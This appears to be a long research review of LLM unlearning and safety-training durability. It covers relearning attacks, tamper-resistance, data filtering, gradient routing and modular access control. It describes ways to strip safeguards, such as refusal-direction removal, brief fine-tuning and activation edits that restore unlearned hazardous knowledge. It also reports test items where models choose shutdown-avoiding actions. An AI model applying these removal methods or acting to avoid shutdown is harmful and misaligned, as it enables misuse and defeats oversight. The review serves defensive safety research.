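Deeb and Roger avoided reteaching the answers by using facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them (T), and tested it on the remaining fifth (V). Since nobody could work out V from T, a model that improves on V must already have had the information in its weights.

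They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts came from pretraining and included event years, general exam questions and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of dual-use biology and cybersecurity. They calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V) / (accuracy of the original model on V)

after retraining both models on T. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, counting only models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the material they were supposed to keep.

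That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores about 57%. It has then regained about 80% of the original's lead over guessing.

In the test on event years, the researchers strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on retained material fell to 25%. Retraining on T still restored much of its accuracy on V.

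Facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove. The researchers taught the model random birth years for invented people and then tried to remove them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. The result fits the idea that fine-tuning adds something more superficial than pretraining does, though it comes from a single dataset. It also suggests that benchmarks based on invented facts make unlearning look more effective than it is.

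Deeb and Roger checked that their test could detect hidden knowledge by building a model that certainly had some. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss knowledge if unlearning blocked every fact separately, because restoring some facts would then not restore the rest.

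### Comparing unlearning with refusal training

If unlearning only blocks access to knowledge, it may be no deeper than refusal training. Łucki, Wei and colleagues compared the two in versions of the chat model Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. They trained refusal with direct preference optimization and scored the resulting model on its most probable answer, even if it would have refused to give it.

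| | Original model | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any intervention | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After very light fine-tuning | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After changes to the activations only | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The fine-tuning used text from outside the forget set, so it is very unlikely to have taught the model the answers. After fine-tuning on more such text, all three versions recovered completely. For RMU, changing the activations along certain directions was enough to restore the original accuracy, much as removing the refusal direction largely stops a chat model from refusing.

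RMU removed the answers from the activations more thoroughly than refusal training did. When the researchers decoded answers from each layer's activations, they got about half of the questions right for the refusal-trained model but only 31.8% for RMU. Yet RMU was the easiest to reverse, so information can be almost unreadable in a model's activations and still be present in its weights.

Łucki and colleagues also found that small sets of weights, between 0.9% and 2.4% of the total, caused much of the unlearning. Removing them raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points for every method. RMU seems to add something small and loosely coupled. That description fits NPO less well, because the same interventions recovered less of the knowledge.

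*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on a Llama 3 8B chat model. Unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to between 24% and 32%. Prompt attacks raised it to 39% at most, so a developer who tested only prompts could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But changes to the weights or activations brought seven of the eight versions back to between 57% and 71%. The researchers also found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods.

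The eighth version reached only 36%. Its developers designed the method to resist tampering, but the model could barely write fluently afterwards, and its score for longer answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12. Because the method damaged the model so much, this result does not show that the method can remove knowledge selectively.

### Where robustness stands in 2026

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and many different inputs share the strongest directions. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along these strong directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. Using a linear approximation, the researchers derive

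share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change along a strong direction, it has reversed only about 4.5% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The single linear layer behaved the same way, with training correcting strong directions long before weak ones.

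Xiao and colleagues therefore aimed unlearning at the weak directions. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), ignores the strongest directions when it calculates the loss. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier method that removes strong directions from the gradient. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, using Deeb and Roger's split. "MLP Breaking" pushes the outputs of the MLP layers away from their original directions.

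| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The last row is a large improvement on the methods of 2024, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Most of the gain came from CIR, and MCU on its own made little difference. It is less clear that the knowledge is gone. The formula implies that retraining still reverses changes along weak directions, but slowly. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited retraining could not reliably reverse these changes, because the gradients along weak directions average out. However, the comparison does not include a model that never learned the material.

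The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes another explanation for fragile unlearning. NPO leaves the weights in a narrow dip in the loss, so a small change to them is enough to undo the unlearning. Some newer methods therefore train the model so that the unlearning survives even the most damaging small change to its weights.

Other studies suggest that many methods suppress particular wordings. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with a reference model that had never learned the facts. Many matched the reference on the phrasings used in training but still showed knowledge of the facts when the wording changed. Methods that train on a loss were especially prone to this, with 77–87% of their models failing the test on new phrasings. Methods that edit the weights directly made models forget across phrasings but damaged other knowledge.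 Only 3 of 820 models met all of the study's criteria, which the study attributes to its fixed thresholds. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) similarly argues that harmless text restores forgotten content mainly when its sentences resemble that content in structure rather than topic.

The same block may also apply to many facts. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible forgotten knowledge was inside unlearned models before retraining. The measurement predicted how much each model would recover, but not which facts. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that unlearning disables a shared pathway for retrieving facts and leaves the individual facts in place. That would explain why retraining on T restores V.

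Hiding and removal can also be stages of the same process. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moved a model's weights gradually from their original values to their unlearned ones. The model stopped repeating the forgotten text word for word before its underlying knowledge declined. But moving the weights further does not guarantee removal. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared two predictors of resistance to relearning: the size of the change, and whether it affected weights that mattered more for the forgotten material than for everything else. The second was more reliable.

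### Leaving the material out of pretraining

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the need to delete knowledge, because the model never learns it. It also provides something close to the comparison that most unlearning studies lack. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8–9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

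The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change.

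Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt. Circuit breaking did, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. The models were also small and not very capable, and the tests were multiple-choice questions, which measure factual knowledge better than practical skill.

Filtering training data seems to work less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the reason is that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or willing to help with a crime.

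In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

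The effect grew with model size, but it's unclear whether it continues at the scale of commercial models. Filtering was also ten times more robust to harmful fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. Refusal training on medical questions generalized better in filtered models than in unfiltered ones, so a model doesn't need detailed knowledge of a subject to learn to decline questions about it.

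### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Developers can't filter the pretraining data of a model they have already trained, but they can distill the model by training a new network to imitate it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested an ideal case. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

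Judging by outputs, no unlearning method could achieve a better result. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle. They repeated the experiment with a network that had also learned to copy the oracle but had started from random weights, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

Both students had learned to produce the same outputs, so the difference came from where they started. Gradient descent tends to end near its starting point. If it starts from the bilingual model, a nearby solution can keep most of the machinery for Korean and block its effect on the output. A random network has no such machinery, and the oracle's outputs contain no competent Korean for it to learn from.

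The same should hold when the teacher is an unlearned model, as long as the hidden ability doesn't show in its outputs. Lee and colleagues tested this with three unlearning methods, including gradient difference and RMU, on Korean and on multiplication and division. Distillation made relearning slower in every case, sometimes nearly as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. It worked less well when RMU removed arithmetic imperfectly, because the student then learned from a worse teacher.

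Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights only partly, using

θ′ = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

where θ is the unlearned weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to erase and β scales the noise. They then trained the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. A larger α made the model more resistant to relearning but required more training. At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

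The results were weaker for Gemma 2 2B. The method made the model more resistant to relearning dual-use biology and cybersecurity, but its average MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods balanced robustness and ability about as well. The researchers think they trained the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. Developers who already distil large models into smaller ones could add unlearning beforehand with little extra compute.

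### What fast relearning can prove

Retraining can raise a model's score without restoring old knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors, although the model was older than the dataset, so it could not have read about them. It may have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. O'Brien and colleagues found one such pattern in WMDP, where always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so they used versions of the test that were harder to guess.

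Measured recovery also depends on how researchers read off the model's answer. Feng and colleagues found that retraining usually restored the original accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Recovery was much weaker, especially after NPO, when they compared the probabilities of the written-out answers. Scoring by letter can therefore understate how well unlearning has worked. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, warns of the opposite error, that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates it.

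Related knowledge can also speed up relearning, and unlearning leaves most of a model's knowledge of biology intact. For example, general features for storytelling might partly explain why the story-writing models recovered their plot twists so quickly.

Controls in two studies limit how much these objections can explain. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the invented birth years, and it got at most 31.2% of the held-out ones right. They had no such control for facts from pretraining, because every version of Llama 3 had read them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models partly serve as that control for biology, because they had general knowledge but lacked the dangerous material. They resisted training on that material for thousands of steps, while leading unlearning methods failed within 16. The models and training conditions differed, but related knowledge alone is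 unlikely to explain so large a gap.

In Zhou's experiment with invented facts, a third copy of the model first learned a wrong answer to the same question. It then learned the right answer no faster than the copy that had learned no answer, so familiarity with the question was not enough to produce the faster relearning.

Comparisons with retrained models in other areas give mixed results. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), models treated with two methods that had seemed to work recovered a forgotten category sooner than models retrained without it, while a model treated with a third method did not recover it during the test. *UNO* (2025) found that image generators relearned a forgotten feature of faces faster than a retrained model did, but a forgotten handwritten digit more slowly. So unlearning may sometimes remove information, or at least make it harder to learn again.

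Even a well-controlled relearning test shows only that information survived, not that the original circuit did, because retraining could either restore the old route to a fact or build a new route to the same stored information. Łucki and colleagues recovered knowledge from a model unlearned with RMU without changing its weights. This is better evidence that the old circuit still works, because the model could use only the computation it already had.

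## Whether safety training can be made to reach deeper

Developers usually teach a model to refuse near the end of training, using a small share of the training data. Safety could be shallow because of this schedule or because of gradient descent itself. If gradient descent is the cause, safety behavior taught earlier should be no harder to remove. Recent experiments suggest the schedule matters a good deal, though starting earlier isn't always better.

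### Safety lessons during pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining data of a language model with 1.7 billion weights. They rated web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. They used another language model to rewrite the mildly and moderately harmful text to keep the facts and explain the dangers. They turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request, and into essays on why the behaviour described is wrong.

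For some models, the training data also had a special tag scattered through unsafe passages. When these models generate text, a search method called SafeBeam extends several possible responses in parallel and at each step drops the half that seem most likely to lead to the tag.

All the models then went through instruction training that included refusals, and afterwards they answered almost no harmful requests. The difference appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which tends to erode refusals.

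| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same with moral essays | 20.0% |
| The same with harm tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Filtering out harmful material made the models slightly worse here, although filtering works well for removing knowledge. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits the overlap rule for a single linear layer. Pretraining on harmful material with explanations of the harm could give the model a shared representation of harmful requests, which later refusal training could use.

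The study also trained a model with the harm tags only in instruction training. After fine-tuning on the mathematics problems, it answered about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for the model whose pretraining included the tags. But that second model was also trained on far more tagged text, so the difference may reflect the amount of tagged text as well as when it was introduced. The lowest figures also depend on SafeBeam, which anyone running the model on their own computer can switch off. The 20.0% figure is more relevant in that case, but even that was measured after harmless fine-tuning, not after a deliberate attempt to remove the safeguards.

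Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, separated timing from quantity more directly. They used the same kind of model and introduced the safety material at the start, after 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, or never. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% produced the safest models before and after instruction training, and safety held up best under fine-tuning on the mathematics problems when the material was introduced after about 20%. With SafeBeam, the models were safest when the material was included from the start.

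The earliest start didn't always give the best safety results, even though it leaves room for the most safety material, so timing seems to matter separately from quantity. Starting early didn't reduce general ability, with average benchmark scores of 37.2% for the earliest start and 36.1% for safe text only. However, the error bars on the safety results reflect repeated sampling of answers, so they don't show how much two pretraining runs on the same schedule would differ.

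### Examples of well-behaved AI

If a model learns its personas from pretraining text, stories about well-behaved AI systems might strengthen a good persona. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well. They gave another model documents in which the AI acts badly.

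Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which would help an AI pursue its own ends, for instance by avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose that action before any fine-tuning. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first column but not the second.

| Pretraining data | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
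| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference optimization. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI.

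This is good evidence that the effects of pretraining can outlast ordinary fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning data did little to oppose what the models had learned. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, while the test questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Training on a different subject is a weaker test than training in the opposite direction. Tice and colleagues report that the effect also survived further harmless training, but that it did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

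Adding the synthetic documents late in pretraining gave most of the benefit. One model was trained on them only in a final billion tokens of pretraining, half of them synthetic. After fine-tuning, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points with the added documents. The models were also too small for realistic tests of behaviour, and choosing the right option in a quiz is much easier than acting well over a long task.

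### What a model learns last before fine-tuning

A developer may consider two models interchangeable if they refuse equally often after supervised fine-tuning. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, show that such models can respond quite differently to the next stage. They took a model with a billion weights after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six copies. Each copy trained on 500 million more tokens of one kind:

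- ordinary web text
- web text chosen with a different filter
- writing about norms and the governance of AI
- safety text, with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse, and the same preference optimization for helpfulness. The researchers measured

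erosion = refusal rate before preference optimization − refusal rate after it

At the start of this stage, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy refused 88.2%. The web-text copy's refusal rate then fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0, so the safety-text copy ended with the higher rate.

An analysis of variance across all six copies compared the differences between copies with the differences between repeated runs of the same copy. The ratio, F, rose from 3.3 before preference optimization to 16.4 after it. With six copies and three runs of each, values above about 3.1 are statistically significant, so the copies didn't match perfectly at the start. This doesn't explain the main result, because the small initial difference between the safety-text copy and the web-text copy was in the wrong direction.

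Erosion also depended on the order of the texts. It averaged about 21 points when models were trained on filtered web text and then safety text, and 36 points when the order was reversed. The later web text apparently undid much of the safety text's benefit, as we would expect from ordinary forgetting.

Reinforcement learning on an unrelated task gave a similar result. Two copies learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both reaching about 59% accuracy. During this training, refusal fell 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy.

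Nobody knows what the safety text changed inside the model. In one pair of runs, preference optimization moved the weights of both copies equally far, so the safety-text copy didn't keep its refusals by changing less. Measurements along the refusal direction didn't clearly distinguish the copies either. The surviving refusals were fairly indiscriminate, since the safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were, and the safety-text copy scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability.

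The protection shrank as the amount of safety text at the end of pretraining became smaller relative to the training before it. The protection was 9.1 points when the safety text amounted to 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and about 0.5 points at 0.0125%. At 0.1%, the variation between runs was larger than the effect. A model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to reach 1%.

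A heavily pretrained model may need this protection less, though. The web-text copy made from a checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens still refused about 85% of harmful requests after preference optimization, while the copy made at 49 billion tokens refused about 57%.

In these experiments, the same algorithm, fine-tuning data and number of steps produced refusals of different durability, which is evidence against the idea that gradient descent always makes safety equally easy to remove. But durable refusals may still depend on a small separate mechanism, and none of the four pretraining studies ruled this out.

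### Rehearsing the attack

Another approach is to train a model directly against the removal of its safeguards. Tamper-resistance training simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data, then adjusts the original so that the attack works less well. In a simple form, the developer minimises

L_useful(θ) − λ · L_harmful(A(θ))

where θ is the model's weights, A(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack, L_useful is the loss on ordinary tasks and L_harmful is the loss the attacker wants to lower. The minus sign rewards weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, mention one such method, Tampering Attack Resistance, which uses fine-tuning to make unlearning harder to reverse.

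The method takes a lot of compute because each real training step may require many simulated ones. Its protection might also be narrow, as it is with refusals, because the developer chooses the simulated attacker's data, learning rate and number of steps, and the loss covers only attacks within the chosen range.

The independent evidence is discouraging so far. In Che and colleagues' comparison, the tamper-resistant method withstood attacks best but badly damaged the model. Lu and colleagues cite a related method meant to keep a model's activations stable under the disturbances that harmful fine-tuning would cause, but they don't test it.

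### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Instead of making safeguards harder to remove, developers can make dangerous knowledge easier to remove. Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which decides during training which weights may learn from which data. The network makes its predictions as usual, but a mask blocks some of the gradients on the way back. For an activation a, the method uses

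m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. If m = 1, training proceeds normally, and if m = 0, no learning signal passes through this activation. To remove the knowledge later, the developer deletes the weights that were allowed to learn it.

The method does not need a label on every dangerous sentence (if it did, filtering would be simpler), because it also captures related unlabelled material, an effect the researchers call absorption. In one model, they directed learning about the single word "California" to one number in the residual stream, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that number too. The labelled examples create a feature, and similar examples then use it because it already reduces their loss. Gradient descent's tendency to reuse existing mechanisms often helps dangerous abilities survive safety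 training, but here it helps gather them in one place.

In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to a chosen set of neurons and then deleted those neurons. Loss at first rose by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the deletion damaged performance on both. After a short repair and then brief retraining on two virology documents, loss was still 0.18 higher on biology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary educational text, so the remaining effect was selective but small.

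Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by masking the gradients of the weights themselves. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. After they deleted these parts, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to do as well on biology as a model trained on everything, the same number as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 50. Training with the improved method took about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

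The researchers also measured how much knowledge leaked into the other weights when labels were missing. A small bilingual model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, it retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of that amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is very small.

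Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights. They added small modules to each MLP layer for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The layer computes

h_out = E_core(h) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h)

where E_core is the shared part, Eᵢ is module i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 16 possible versions from one training run. A version with some modules off performed much like a model trained without that data, including after brief retraining on the missing subject.

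The modular model's advantage over filtering appeared when half the training data had no labels. The study measures a model's knowledge of a subject as the share of ordinary training that would give the same loss. On subjects the models were supposed to lack, the modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered one 0.85. A score of 0.60 is still far from zero, partly because training on general text also improves a model's predictions of specialised text.

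When the data was completely labeled, a simpler method did about as well. The researchers trained a core model without the sensitive data, froze it, and then added each subject as a LoRA adapter. This method deliberately adds to the model instead of revising it. Performance generally fell when several adapters were on at once, whereas the modules combined well.

The simulated attack in this study used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect more retraining to bring back some of the knowledge, as it would with filtered models. They also don't know whether instruction training or reinforcement learning would weaken the separation. If a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to remove it without harming the useful one.

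Gradient routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world to reach two kinds of square, one wanted and one unwanted, and directed what it learned about each kind to a separate module. Switching off the unwanted module made the agent seek the wanted squares, even when the researchers could check as few as 1% of squares during training. This required the remaining module to act sensibly by itself, a condition that may not hold for a behaviour like deception in a language model.

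### Edits that developers can undo

Developers can also confine a refusal to chosen weights. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, first look for MLP components that strongly influence whether a chat model refuses a certain kind of request. They then train two copies of the model on harmful requests, one to refuse and one to comply, and allow only the weights of those components to change, typically under 5% of the total. The edited model is

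θ′ = θ₀ + α · (θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ₀ is the original model, θ⁺ is the copy that refuses, θ⁻ is the copy that complies and α sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting the two copies cancels the changes they have in common, such as getting used to the format of the prompts.

The table compares this edit with a similar one that may change any weight. It shows refusal rates for two of the study's five categories, averaged across its six Llama and Gemma models.

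| Model | Crime: harmful / harmless requests refused | Legal advice: harmful / harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.2% / 0.9% | 3.3% / 0.9% |
| Edit to any weights | 83.2% / 17.6% | 35.7% / 8.9% |
| Edit to the circuit only | 83.5% / 3.7% | 33.1% / 5.3% |

For crime, restricting the edit kept the same protection and avoided most of the needless refusals. It worked less well for legal advice, where the models still did not refuse about two thirds of the requests. Perhaps the models had no strong existing signal for requests that call for a qualified lawyer, so a small edit had less to amplify.

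Such an edit makes safety more selective, but we have no reason to expect it to make safety deeper. Subtracting α · (θ⁺ − θ⁻) restores the original model exactly. This is convenient for developers, who can withdraw a mistaken refusal policy without retraining. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on supervised fine-tuning, also treats reversibility as a goal.

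### Who can remove the separate part

Modularity can weaken or strengthen protection against misuse, depending on which part of the model is separate. If refusal is separate, a developer can inspect and correct it, but anyone who holds the weights can delete it and keep a fully capable model. If dangerous knowledge is separate, the developer can delete it before publishing the weights, and an attacker then has to teach it to the model again.

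The best approach also depends on whether people can only send prompts to a model on the developer's servers or have its weights and can retrain it.

| Approach | Against people who can only send prompts | Against people who can retrain the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training with reasoning, or beyond the first words | Helps against many jailbreaks | Little protection, since further training can undo it |
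| Safety material in pretraining | Makes the model less willing to cause harm | Slows accidental erosion, with little evidence against deliberate attacks |
| Tamper-resistance training | Not its purpose | Aims at exactly this, but at a high cost to ability so far |
| Removing knowledge by filtering, routing or distillation | Helps unless the prompt supplies the missing information | The strongest protection so far, though enough data and training can restore the knowledge |
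| Refusal edits confined to a circuit | More selective refusals | Little protection, especially if the original weights are public |

Customers who fine-tune a model through the developer's service fall between the two groups. They can change the weights, but the developer still controls the training and can mix in safety examples, limit changes to the opening words of refusals, or test the result before the customer uses it. The developer can't impose these measures on someone who has a private copy of the model.

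The developer of a hosted model with modules can also switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. A user without access can't bring the module back with a clever prompt, because its computation doesn't run. But the complete model is still on the developer's servers, and anyone who stole it would have the modules too.
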